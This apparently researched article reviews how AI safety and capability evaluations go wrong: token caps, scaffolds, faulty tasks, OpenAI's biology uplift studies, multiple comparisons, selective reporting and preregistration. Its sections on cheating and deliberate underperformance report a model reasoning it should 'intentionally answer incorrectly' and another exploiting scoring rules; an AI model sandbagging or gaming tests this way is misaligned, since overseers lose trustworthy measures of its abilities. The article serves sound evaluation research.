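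*BioSecBench-Refusal (2026)*, a biosecurity test, leaves refused and failed runs out of its pass rate and reports refusals separately, which is better than counting refusals as failures. But if the model refuses the most dangerous tasks, its pass rate on the other tasks may not apply to those. Switching off the safeguards, as AISI did for GPT-6.2 Astra, avoids this problem.

Evaluators can also mistake a model's inability for good behavior. In an audit of 32 models, *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) attributes the apparent safety of one group to their limited ability to generate biological sequences. It predicts that these models will become less safe as they improve, even if they refuse just as often.

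### Too few tokens and attempts

To control costs, testers usually cap the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may use, and a model that reaches the cap fails the task.

In *More compute, more capability*, AISI measured how much the token cap affects models' results on its cybersecurity tests. It estimated each model's 80% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model has an 80% chance of completing. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon of the most capable models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. About 8% of the tasks were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens.

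A low token cap affects the hardest tasks most, because the number of tokens a model needs rises with the time a skilled person would take. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete its 32-step simulated network attack. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A low cap also hides progress, because newer models make better use of large budgets. Across models released over a one-year period, the upward trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

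AISI acknowledges that its 2.5-million-token cap understates what models can do. It keeps the cap for some tests because models succeed too often without it for AISI to calculate a time horizon, and because a fixed cap lets it compare models. These are good reasons to use a low cap for comparisons, but the resulting scores are not upper limits on capability.

#### When more tokens do not help

The effect of a larger token budget varies widely between tests. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far larger budgets than usual on five tests outside cybersecurity. Increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores on FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, by an average of 12 percentage points. On HealthBench, a medical test, increasing it from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only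 0.3 points.

*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports that quadrupling Claude Opus 4.5's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon on software tasks. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that higher spending raised scores on Cybench, a set of offensive security exercises, but did not meaningfully improve scores on a defensive security test.

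Testers can check whether their token budget is large enough by plotting the score against tokens used. McFadyen and colleagues consider remaining growth weak if the score rises by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, all ten models were still improving faster than that at 50 million tokens. METR (2026) notes that the common practice of reporting the score at the plateau does not work if the score never levels off. One alternative is to choose a target score and report how many tokens a model needs to reach it.

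#### Second chances and feedback

Many tests let a model submit only one answer. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit further answers within the same run, and gave credit if any of them was right, the average gain ranged from 6 percentage points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

On Humanity's Last Exam, further attempts raised the model's score by 25 points when it received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and by 9 points when it did not. The relevant figure depends on the danger being assessed. Someone attacking a computer system can often see whether an attempt worked, while someone following a laboratory protocol may not learn for days whether a step failed, or why.

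### Weak prompting, missing tools and no fine-tuning

A model that works on long tasks needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it instructions and tools and returns the result of each action. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on general tasks such as searching the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy was 28 percentage points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst, while the difference for GPT-5.5 was about 6 points.

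The 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software defect. Counting those runs as failures reduced the gap to 14 points, because the defect mostly affected the two better scaffolds. The weakest scaffold also had somewhat different tools, so the gap does not isolate the effect of prompting.

Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models, but the results did not support this, so testers cannot assume that a stronger model will make up for a poor setup. Starace also cites a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of programming tasks with little elicitation effort and 62.2% with more.

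A specialized scaffold does not always beat a simple one. METR compared its general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had optimized for their own models. When METR recalculated the time horizons on many resamples of the data, Claude Code beat METR's scaffolds in 50.7% of the samples and Codex did in 14.5%, so neither was clearly better than METR's scaffolds. METR thinks this may be partly because people normally use these products interactively, while its tests run without human input.

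Missing tools, like weak prompting, can make a model look less capable than it is. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which adding missing tools often improved performance by more than 10%. Reading the record of a failed run can reveal this problem, for example when a model repeatedly tries to open a type of file that its software cannot read.

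Some abilities may appear only after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model or steals a closed one can fine-tune it. A developer who tests only with prompts has therefore not tested what these people could get the model to do. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that testers state in advance how much fine-tuning, computing power and other support the model will have, and vary these where possible.

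### Faulty tasks

Even a well-equipped model will fail if the task is impossible or the scoring program rejects correct answers. Such faults are common. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks (2025)* examined ten tests for AI agents (models that act through software tools) and found faults in the tasks of seven and in the scoring of seven.

Kirgis and colleagues found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, which tests models as customer service agents. In some, the required answer contradicted the airline policy the model had to follow. After the researchers removed the faulty tasks, the average share of tasks that a model solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply an average of 1.6% on the faulty tasks. The researchers partly relied on very low success rates to develop their method for finding errors, so they could have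 removed some tasks that were merely hard, although they checked each one by hand.

Tests can also score individual runs incorrectly. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 runs that five tests had recorded as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of the runs the agent had succeeded, and in 4.7% the task was broken. One task asked for the battery level of a simulated computer that had no battery data. The error rate was about 22% on two of the tests and zero among the 24 failures reviewed on a third. They did not review recorded successes, some of which may also have been wrong.

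#### Tasks that no model solves

Tasks that every model fails can seem like the best evidence of what AI cannot do. Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, examined 125 such tasks from the development of a test of computer work:

| What the audit found | Tasks |
|---|---|
| No fault found, and the author's solution passes | 78 |
| The author's own solution fails | 14 |
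| Technical breakdowns caused at least half of the failures | 8 |
| Models can pass only by exploiting the scoring program | 4 |
| Too little evidence to decide | 21 |

On one task, all 18 attempts ended in a technical breakdown before the model had done any substantial work. The leaderboard showed 0% for this task, the same score as for a task with a working solution that models had failed in all 33 attempts.

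Running the task author's solution is a positive control. It shows that the scoring program accepts at least one correct answer, but not that it accepts every correct answer. For 53 of the 78 tasks that passed the audit, the researchers had only one run of that solution. They also submitted empty answers as a negative control, to check that the program would reject them.

Testers also have to decide whether a task is faulty or the model made a mistake. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models (2026)* does this by comparing the instructions with what the scoring program requires. If the model ignores a clear instruction, the model made the mistake. If the scoring program requires something the instructions leave out, the task is faulty, even if the model also made other mistakes.

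#### Cheating

Capability tests are harder to score when a model cheats. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR estimated the length of task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers its test unreliable at the higher figure. The lower figure may be too low, because the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating. A tester could check by closing the loophole and rerunning them.

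### Deliberate underperformance

A model may also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Kirgis and colleagues cite a record in which OpenAI's model o3 reasoned that it would be penalized for doing too well on physics questions, so "we should intentionally answer incorrectly." In another record, o3 considered underperforming but then answered honestly. These examples show that sandbagging can happen, but not how often it does.

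The fourth row of the first table shows the possible effect. Suppose 90% of capable models pass a test when they try their best, but the model being tested deliberately fails half the time. If it is capable, its chance of passing is then 45%, so one failure divides the odds that it is capable by 1.6. A tester who had measured the 90% pass rate on a cooperative positive control would wrongly divide those odds by 9.

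Adding more tests may not solve this. Kaur argues that if a model follows a single strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested, its results on different tests all depend on that strategy, which limits how much testers can learn by combining them. Fine-tuning the model on correct answers might recover the hidden ability, and testers can use the password method described earlier to check whether it does.

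Testers can also look for signs of sandbagging in a model's written reasoning. METR relied on test scores, the model's reasoning, and OpenAI's statements about training and elicitation when it concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed low risk for the threats it examined. This evidence is more informative than scores alone, but some of it came from the model's own developer.

### OpenAI's biology tests of o1-preview

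OpenAI's September 2024 release of o1-preview shows how several of these problems can affect a single safety decision. OpenAI rated the model "medium" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk because it helped trained experts plan an attack more than Google search did. A "high" rating would have meant that the model could meaningfully help someone with only basic training, such as an introductory biology course, create such a threat. OpenAI's policy would then have barred it from releasing the model without further safeguards.

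OpenAI held that o1-preview did not reach this level, because creating such a threat "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace." It was developing a laboratory test with Los Alamos National Laboratory but released the model before the test was finished. It used three multiple-choice tests as early indicators instead.

Luca Righetti examined these tests the following month on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Righetti argued that they would support OpenAI's conclusion only if they were clearly easier than helping a novice and o1-preview clearly failed them. The scores were:

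| Test | What it asks | o1-preview | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Find what is wrong with a laboratory protocol | 74.5% (near-final version), 81% (final version) | About 79%, with internet access |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Recall practical details that are obscure outside the field | 69.1% (near-final version) | Not reported |
| Cloning Scenarios | Work out the results of multi-step DNA experiments | 39.4% (near-final version) | 60%, with specialized software |

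ProtocolQA is the easiest of the three tests, so failing it would have been good evidence that the model could not help a novice. But o1-preview did about as well as the experts, which OpenAI's system card did not mention.

The second test had no expert score to compare with the model's 69%. Tests of this kind often contain errors, and Righetti notes that only 43% of the virology questions in MMLU, a widely used test, were free of them. Experts might therefore not have scored much above 69% either, so the model's score is not clear evidence of failure.

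Cloning Scenarios was the only test on which the model clearly scored below the experts. It had just 41 questions, but the upper end of a 95% interval around the model's score was about 55%, still below the experts' 60%. Guessing would give 20%. But a model could fail this test and still be useful to a novice, because the test is meant to measure help with professional research, and some of the threats involve no cloning. If, for example, only 30% of models able to help a novice reached expert level on this test, and 5% of those unable to help did, one failure would reduce the odds that a model could help a novice by only about a quarter.

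#### What better elicitation might have changed

The experts could use DNA software and break each problem into steps, while o1-preview had to answer in one go without the software. As an example of how much tools can matter, Righetti cites a Google team that used specialized tools to raise GPT-4 Turbo's score on a cybersecurity test from about 5–25% to 75–100% several months after the model's release. But when the US AI Safety Institute gave o1-preview and other models tools that included DNA software, it found no clear improvement on the cloning test.

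Testing the model alone also does not show what a person might achieve with it. In an earlier OpenAI test with written answers, novices scored 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o. GPT-4o alone later scored close to zero, but Righetti cautions that OpenAI may have changed the questions or the scoring between these results.

Righetti concluded only that these tests could not establish whether o1-preview could help a novice build a weapon. OpenAI may still have been right that hands-on skills were the main obstacle. Righetti also credits OpenAI with publishing enough detail for outsiders to check its reasoning, which other companies often did not do. OpenAI could have improved its assessment by allowing for future improvements in elicitation. Anthropic, for example, had estimated a 30% chance that Claude 3 would cross one of Anthropic's warning thresholds within three months as techniques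 improved.

#### Later models and ratings

OpenAI has since changed how it handles this uncertainty. In July 2025, it treated its ChatGPT agent as "high" capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Under this approach, an inconclusive test leads to more safeguards, whereas for o1-preview it had led to a lower rating.

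The tests have become more demanding too. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models with PhD-level experts at writing protocols for bacteriology, virology and chemistry, which is closer to laboratory work than answering multiple-choice questions. Once a developer assumes that a model can help a novice, the more pressing question is whether its safeguards would stop it from doing so. Under-elicitation still matters for higher risk levels, and for any developer that wants to show a model does not need those safeguards.

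### Would ordinary misusers get this much from a model?

Some people object that intensive elicitation exaggerates the danger, because few criminals have a testing institute's staff, software and budget. The objection is fair when the highest score is used to forecast typical misuse. For example, a test that allows hundreds of answers and confirms the right one may give a model help that a real user would not have.

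Some of the largest gains in measured performance require little skill or money. AISI found that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance on its simulated network attacks by up to 59%, and the operator needed no particular technical skill to do this. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that on shorter tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

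The price of one run can mislead readers if most runs fail. The security company Irregular, which worked with AISI on these tests, therefore proposes reporting the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If a $10 run succeeds 2% of the time, a success costs $500 on average. Readers can use this figure to judge who could afford the attack, which they can't do from the success rate or the price of a run alone.

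McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results across the whole range of budgets, because low-budget scores are relevant to what people with few resources could do and high-budget scores to what well-funded groups could do. To find out what ordinary users could do, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend comparing people alone, the model alone, and people using the model through a realistic interface. People using the model can do better than the model alone, as the novices with GPT-4o may have done, so even a strongly elicited model's score is not an upper limit on what a person could do with its help.

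AISI expects more people to be able to afford large budgets as the cost per token falls. A developer deciding whether to release a model therefore has to consider what users will be able to afford for as long as it is available. For an open-weight model, that period has no end, because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

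## Multiple comparisons and selective reporting

Most safety evaluations produce many results. A developer may test a dozen categories of harm, several languages and several versions of a model, and run a significance test on each comparison. By the usual convention, each test has a 5% chance of declaring a difference that does not exist. Across m independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is

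1 − 0.95ᵐ,

which is 40% for 10 tests and 64% for 20.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a p-value has to be below 0.25% instead of 5% to count as significant, and the chance of any false positive falls back to 5% at most. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, checked this by simulating 2,000 evaluations of four equally good models. Comparing every pair takes six tests. Without a correction, 19% of the evaluations showed at least one false difference, compared with 4% after the Bonferroni correction. (Six independent tests would have given 26%, but comparisons that share a model tend to go wrong together.)

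Correcting for multiple comparisons also makes real differences harder to detect, so it can hide a danger when a significant result would mean that a model is dangerous. But when a significant result would mean that a safeguard works, testers who skip the correction will credit safeguards that do nothing.

### OpenAI's GPT-4 biology study

The best-known dispute in AI safety over correcting for multiple comparisons concerns OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), an uplift trial with 100 participants. Fifty were biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4. The experts assigned GPT-4 used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions.

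Every participant completed five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, from forming an idea to release. Graders who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also recorded the time taken and how difficult participants found each task. Experts with GPT-4 scored on average 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than experts without it. Among students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41 points.

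OpenAI ran a one-sided test for each metric on each task in each group, for a total of 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 tests. A Bonferroni correction for all of them would set the significance threshold at 0.1%. None of the differences was significant after correction, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. OpenAI added in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and therefore made no correction.

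#### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the footnote contained the real result. The Bonferroni correction is meant for researchers who search through many unrelated outcomes without a clear prior hypothesis. OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis, that access to the model makes people more accurate, and Marcus thought a single test of it needed no correction.

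Marcus is right that running 50 separate tests was a poor way to answer this question. Suppose GPT-4 raises experts' scores on every task by 0.45 standard deviations, and a participant's scores on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.3. With 25 people in each group, a test of one task at the 0.1% threshold has about a 6% chance of detecting the effect. A single test of participants' average scores at the 5% threshold has a 76% chance, because averaging removes much of the noise in individual tasks.

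It is less clear that total accuracy was the one hypothesis. OpenAI listed five metrics and named none as primary. Accuracy was the natural choice because OpenAI also used it to define a level of concern (8 out of 10). But innovation, time and difficulty showed no clear effect, and picking accuracy after seeing all five results is also a form of selection. Correcting for five totals would set the significance threshold at 1%, but OpenAI's write-up does not give the p-value needed to apply it.

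OpenAI also did not say whether the footnote referred to experts, students or both. A gain of 0.88 points among 50 experts is statistically significant without correction if their average scores have a standard deviation below about 1.9 points. The students' gain of 0.25 would need one below about 0.5, which would be surprisingly small on a ten-point scale. So the pooled evidence of uplift probably comes mostly from the experts.

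Another pooled test gave a weaker result. OpenAI counted how many tasks each participant completed with a score of at least 8. Experts with GPT-4 completed more, but the effect, though moderately large, was not significant. This does not contradict the footnote, because turning scores into passes and failures discards information. But it counts against a prediction Marcus quotes from a colleague, that a test combining all the metrics would be "massively significant."

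Two of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. On each of the five tasks, more experts in the GPT-4 group than in the control group scored at least 8. Marcus compares this to five coins all landing tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 people did all five tasks, so a group that happened to contain stronger biologists would tend to lead on every one. If scores on different tasks have a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 1 in 6. Marcus also notes that 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the threshold on one task, compared with 1 of 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, at least four of those five successes would fall in the GPT-4 group 17% of the time.

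The study therefore gave some evidence of uplift among experts, and the correction made it easy to overlook. Later accounts, however, overstated this evidence. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, wrote that the results would have been significant without the correction, but OpenAI's footnote covers only total accuracy. Marcus called for a larger study of experts with a single preregistered test, which would have settled the question better than reanalyzing this one.

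#### The cost of missing a danger

OpenAI had doubts about its method. It wrote that in tests of model risk, "false negatives are potentially much more costly than false positives," whereas many modern statistical methods are designed to prevent false positives.

A developer can build this into the threshold. Take the test of average scores from the example above, and assume a 20% chance beforehand that the model gives the stated uplift. If missing a real uplift costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the expected costs are:

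| Threshold for significance | Chance of detecting a real uplift | Expected cost (one false alarm = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 21% | 1.58 |
| 5% | 76% | 0.51 |
| 20% | 94% | 0.28 |

Treating every model as dangerous would give an expected loss of 0.80, so testing at the strictest threshold is worse than not testing. The best threshold depends on the assumed losses and prior probability, but this calculation gives no reason to use 5%, let alone 0.1%.

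Drug regulators have faced the same choice with side effects, and their guidance differs. A European paper on multiple testing says adjustment is counterproductive when tests are used to flag possible risks, according to *Tree‐temporal scan statistics for safety signal detection in vaccine clinical trials*. The international guideline ICH E9 says adjustment is useful even though missed harms are the greater concern. Benda (2017), in *Regulatory issues with multiplicity*, adds that failing to prove harm does not prove its absence.

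Researchers can also prefer a nonsignificant result. Chuard, Vrtílek and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that nonsignificant results are sometimes preferred*, studied experiments in which researchers check that their randomly assigned groups were alike at the start. About 5% of such checks should be significant by chance, but a significant one is embarrassing. Chuard and colleagues call adjusting an analysis to avoid that outcome "reverse P-hacking". A developer testing whether its own model is dangerous has a similar incentive, and could avoid a significant result by applying an unnecessary correction for multiple comparisons. Marcus does not accuse OpenAI of this and thinks the error was probably inadvertent.

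### Choosing the best of several safeguards

When a developer wants to show that a safeguard works, chance findings create false reassurance. Imagine 20 variants of a safeguard, all with a true attack success rate of 10%, each tested on its own 100 prompts. A single variant has a 5.8% chance of scoring 5% or less, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 0.058)²⁰,

or about 70%. On average, the lowest of the 20 scores is 4.8%. A developer who publishes only that score will report less than half the true rate, even though every test was honest.

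If the developer knows that the rate without any of these variants is 10%, a variant has to score 4% or less to be significantly better at the usual threshold. At least one of the 20 useless variants will do so 38% of the time. The Bonferroni correction requires a score of 2% or less, which reduces the chance of a false success to about 4%. But a variant that really halved the rate to 5% would then pass only 12% of the time, compared with 44% without the correction.

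More prompts help with both problems. With 1,000 prompts per variant, the lowest of the 20 scores would average about 8.2%. A solution that takes fewer prompts is to use the first round only to choose a variant, then test that variant again on new prompts. Its expected score in the second round is the true 10%, no matter how many variants the developer tried.

Running all 20 variants on the same prompts makes their scores rise and fall together. This reduces the spread between the scores, so there is less benefit from picking the lowest. Using the same prompts also makes comparisons between variants more precise.

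### Choosing among checkpoints

Developers usually save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and have to choose one to release. The clearest evidence of how this choice affects published scores comes not from safety tests but from Chatbot Arena, a general leaderboard where users compare two anonymous responses and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test several models there privately and publish only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4.

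Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. To measure the effect of chance, they submitted two identical copies of one of their models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them.

Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company exploits that noise when it publishes the best of several scores. The reported intervals of about ±21 points imply a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical models would score about 22 points too high on average.

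Arena estimates the bias at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. The same calculation gives about that figure if the standard error is about 5 points, as it would be with more votes per model. Singh and colleagues report a larger effect, but their simulation results are inconsistent. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. Arena also objects that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ.

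Arena points out that the bias fades as new users vote on the released model, and that choosing a truly better version is legitimate. If a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel, Arena promised to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. This is a way of retesting on new data, but the unpublished scores remain hidden. Willison argues that releasing them would help people judge how well companies are doing.

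Fixed safety tests usually lack this protection. If a developer runs 27 checkpoints through a jailbreak test and publishes the lowest attack success rate, no new votes will come in to correct that rate. The developer would have to retest the chosen checkpoint on prompts not used to select it.

### Choosing metrics, benchmarks and judges

A developer can also test one model in several ways and publish the most favorable result. The choice of measure can make a large difference, even between two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) found that, across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on a test of general knowledge, while root mean squared calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%.

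The Brier score combines two things. For a model that is right with probability a and always states confidence c, the score is

(a − c)² + a(1 − a),

where lower is better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always claims 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time and claims 80% is less well calibrated but scores 0.10. A developer who reports only Brier scores can therefore present a more knowledgeable model as a better calibrated one.

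Ren and colleagues applied the same idea to whole benchmarks. They gave each model a capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, then measured how closely results on each safety benchmark correlated with it. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. In BBQ, a test of social bias, the correlation was 76.8% for questions with enough information to answer and −37.3% for ambiguous questions. Ren and colleagues write that prominent developers such as Google DeepMind have nevertheless reported results on the questions with enough information as a safety measure.

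These correlations show which results would improve without any safety work, but they do not measure how often developers choose benchmarks for that reason. A benchmark that correlates with capability can also measure something valuable, such as truthfulness. The main tests discussed here do not have this problem. More capable models tended to do slightly worse on jailbreak tests (correlations from −28% to −43%) and much worse on a test in which dangerous knowledge lowers the score. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current figures may differ.

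Good results on several benchmarks may also reflect a single improvement. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analyzed eight safety benchmarks across 192 models. Three underlying factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained most of the differences between models. A developer who publishes improvements on three benchmarks that all measure refusal strictness has not shown three separate improvements.

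The choice of judge gives developers similar freedom, since the eight judges that Wan and colleagues compared disagreed even about which model was safer. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) also concludes that the choice can materially affect findings about jailbreaks. A developer who ran all eight judges and published only the lowest rate would be reporting selectively, even if the judge that produced it were reputable.

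*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how much such choices matter. It scored 60,112 responses from six models, comparing direct use with three kinds of scaffold. Its four benchmarks covered bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and the handling of safe and unsafe requests. On one benchmark, an AI judge decided whether the model had refused. Using a simple keyword rule instead would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of the study's five exploratory findings.

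One scaffold had a second copy of the model criticize the first one's response. In the main analysis, this scaffold lowered measured safety by 0.8 percentage points, a small but significant decline. Gringras then tried 384 combinations of nine analytical choices on five of the models, and the same scaffold significantly improved measured safety in 74% of those analyses. An analyst could have published either conclusion using a respectable method. However, a scaffold that split tasks into parts had a consistent effect, and it lowered measured safety by 7.3 points in the main analysis.

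Selective reporting can also make models look less safe, because researchers who study attacks have a reason to publish the methods and models that give the highest success rates. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that readers should not treat academic attack papers or developers' safety reports as a complete and unbiased record of results.

### Preregistration

Researchers can prevent much of this by preregistering a study, which means publishing their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting data. Medicine has long required this for clinical trials. Psychology adopted it after a large project in 2015 repeated published studies and found significant results in only 36% of the repetitions, compared with 97% of the original studies.

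Preregistration works best with a single primary outcome. *Statistical Gems and Cautions*, advice for authors in a dental journal, recommends choosing exactly one per trial in advance. If OpenAI had named experts' total accuracy as its primary outcome, it could have tested that at the 5% threshold and treated everything else as secondary. Marcus would have had little to object to, and OpenAI could not have dismissed a significant result by pointing to 49 other tests.

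In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues that AI experiments need preregistration more than human ones do, because rerunning a model with a new prompt takes seconds and costs pennies, while recruiting more participants is slow and expensive. To demonstrate this, Vaccaro tested models for anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and analysis. The measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could even choose three models whose results agreed and present them as a check on each other.

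Researchers using Vaccaro's template register the exact model version, the full prompts, the judge and its instructions, and how they will handle refusals. They also report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. This matters because a researcher can run the whole experiment privately, find a version that works, and then register it.

To close this loophole, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers register their method and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards, which they cannot have tried. They tested this on two tasks in which the true effect was zero, using 20 models and 11 combinations of prompts and settings. Setups that produced a false effect on one model failed to do so on the next in 73.9% of cases when the task was to spot AI-written peer reviews, and in 72.7%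 when it was to compare the calories in two days' food.

The second figure is less impressive than it looks. A setup counted as producing a false effect if the model picked the second day in at least 53% of 100 comparisons. A model guessing at random would reach that threshold 31% of the time, so about 69% of false effects due to luck would not recur on the next model anyway. The method would still have stopped those false findings, but ordinary retesting might have too. In a preregistered follow-up, six of seven setups that had produced false effects on one model did not produce them on the next.

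A safety tester cannot use this method directly, because the tester usually needs to know whether one particular model is safe, and testing its successor does not show that. But an outside tester can register the prompts, judge and analysis before getting access to a new model. A developer can register them before training finishes, as long as nobody then trains the model on the registered test.

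Gringras writes that preregistration is virtually nonexistent in AI safety evaluation. Gringras preregistered the scaffolding study, but later added a sixth model, changed the main statistical method and replaced a set of questions that turned out not to test sycophancy. The paper lists these changes and the original plan is public, so readers can judge whether each change was reasonable.

A registered plan should not stop testers from reporting a danger they did not expect. Vaccaro separates confirmatory analyses, which test hypotheses stated in advance, from exploratory ones, which suggest new hypotheses. Developers should not rely on an unplanned finding that a safeguard works until a second test confirms it. An unplanned sign that a model can help with a weapon is also weak evidence, but waiting to act on it is riskier, so a developer has good reason to add precautions while running the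 second test.

### Alternatives to Bonferroni

Some evaluations need many tests even when the plan is good. A developer who checks ten categories of harm wants to know which ones changed, and the Bonferroni correction may miss several. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of significant results that are false. The tester ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one for which

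pₖ ≤ (k/m) × q,

where k is its rank and q is the false discovery rate the tester will accept. That result and all those ranked above it count as significant.

Suppose five of ten categories have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.009, 0.018 and 0.035, and the other five have p-values of 0.2 or more. Without correction, five categories are significant at the 5% level. Bonferroni leaves two, and Benjamini–Hochberg with q at 5% leaves four. If the developer is testing for new dangers, it might accept a q of 20%, which keeps all five in this example. If it is testing for improvements to advertise, a q of 5% or less would be more appropriate.

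Corrections can change rankings of real models. Mandujano Reyes compared six small open models on 1,497 general knowledge questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, but only three did after correction with either Bonferroni's method or Holm's, a less strict variant that relaxes the threshold after each significant result. One of those three missed the threshold in another defensible analysis, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a limit of 0.0033.

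That analysis used a hierarchical model, a statistical model that treats individual results as members of a group. Mandujano Reyes used one to account for some questions and subjects being harder than others. Testers can also use one to adjust the scores of many safeguards or categories, by moving each score toward the group average. The adjusted score is

average + w × (score − average), with w = τ²/(τ² + σ²),

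where τ is how much the true rates vary and σ is the random error of each score. In the example with 20 safeguards, the true rates do not vary at all, so τ is zero and the adjusted score of every variant is 10%. If the true rates had a standard deviation of 2 points and each score a random error of 3 points, a variant that scored 5% would have an adjusted score of about 8.5%.

This adjustment removes much of the false reassurance from picking the best score, but it also moves bad scores toward the average. With the same numbers, a category of harm in which 25% of attacks succeeded would have an adjusted rate of about 15%. If that category really is an exception, such as a language that safety training left out, the adjustment will hide much of the problem. A developer should also publish the unadjusted rates and retest the worst category before concluding that its score was bad luck.

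## Small human trials read as evidence of no risk

When people with and without an AI model perform about equally well in an uplift trial, a developer may report "no significant difference," and readers may conclude that the model adds no risk. If the trial was small, this result often means only that the trial had little chance of detecting a difference.

Suppose 4 of 40 novices complete a laboratory task with a search engine, and 5 of 40 complete it with a search engine and an AI model. The difference of 2.5 percentage points is far from statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −12 to +17 points. The model might therefore hinder people, do nothing, or raise the completion rate from 10% to 27%. If the model doubled the rate from 10% to 20%, a trial of this size would find a significant difference only about a third of the time.

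Readers therefore need to know the trial's power and its interval, whose upper end is roughly the largest uplift that the data still allow.

### The Active Site trial

The largest published uplift trial in a working laboratory had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. The research nonprofit Active Site ran it over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

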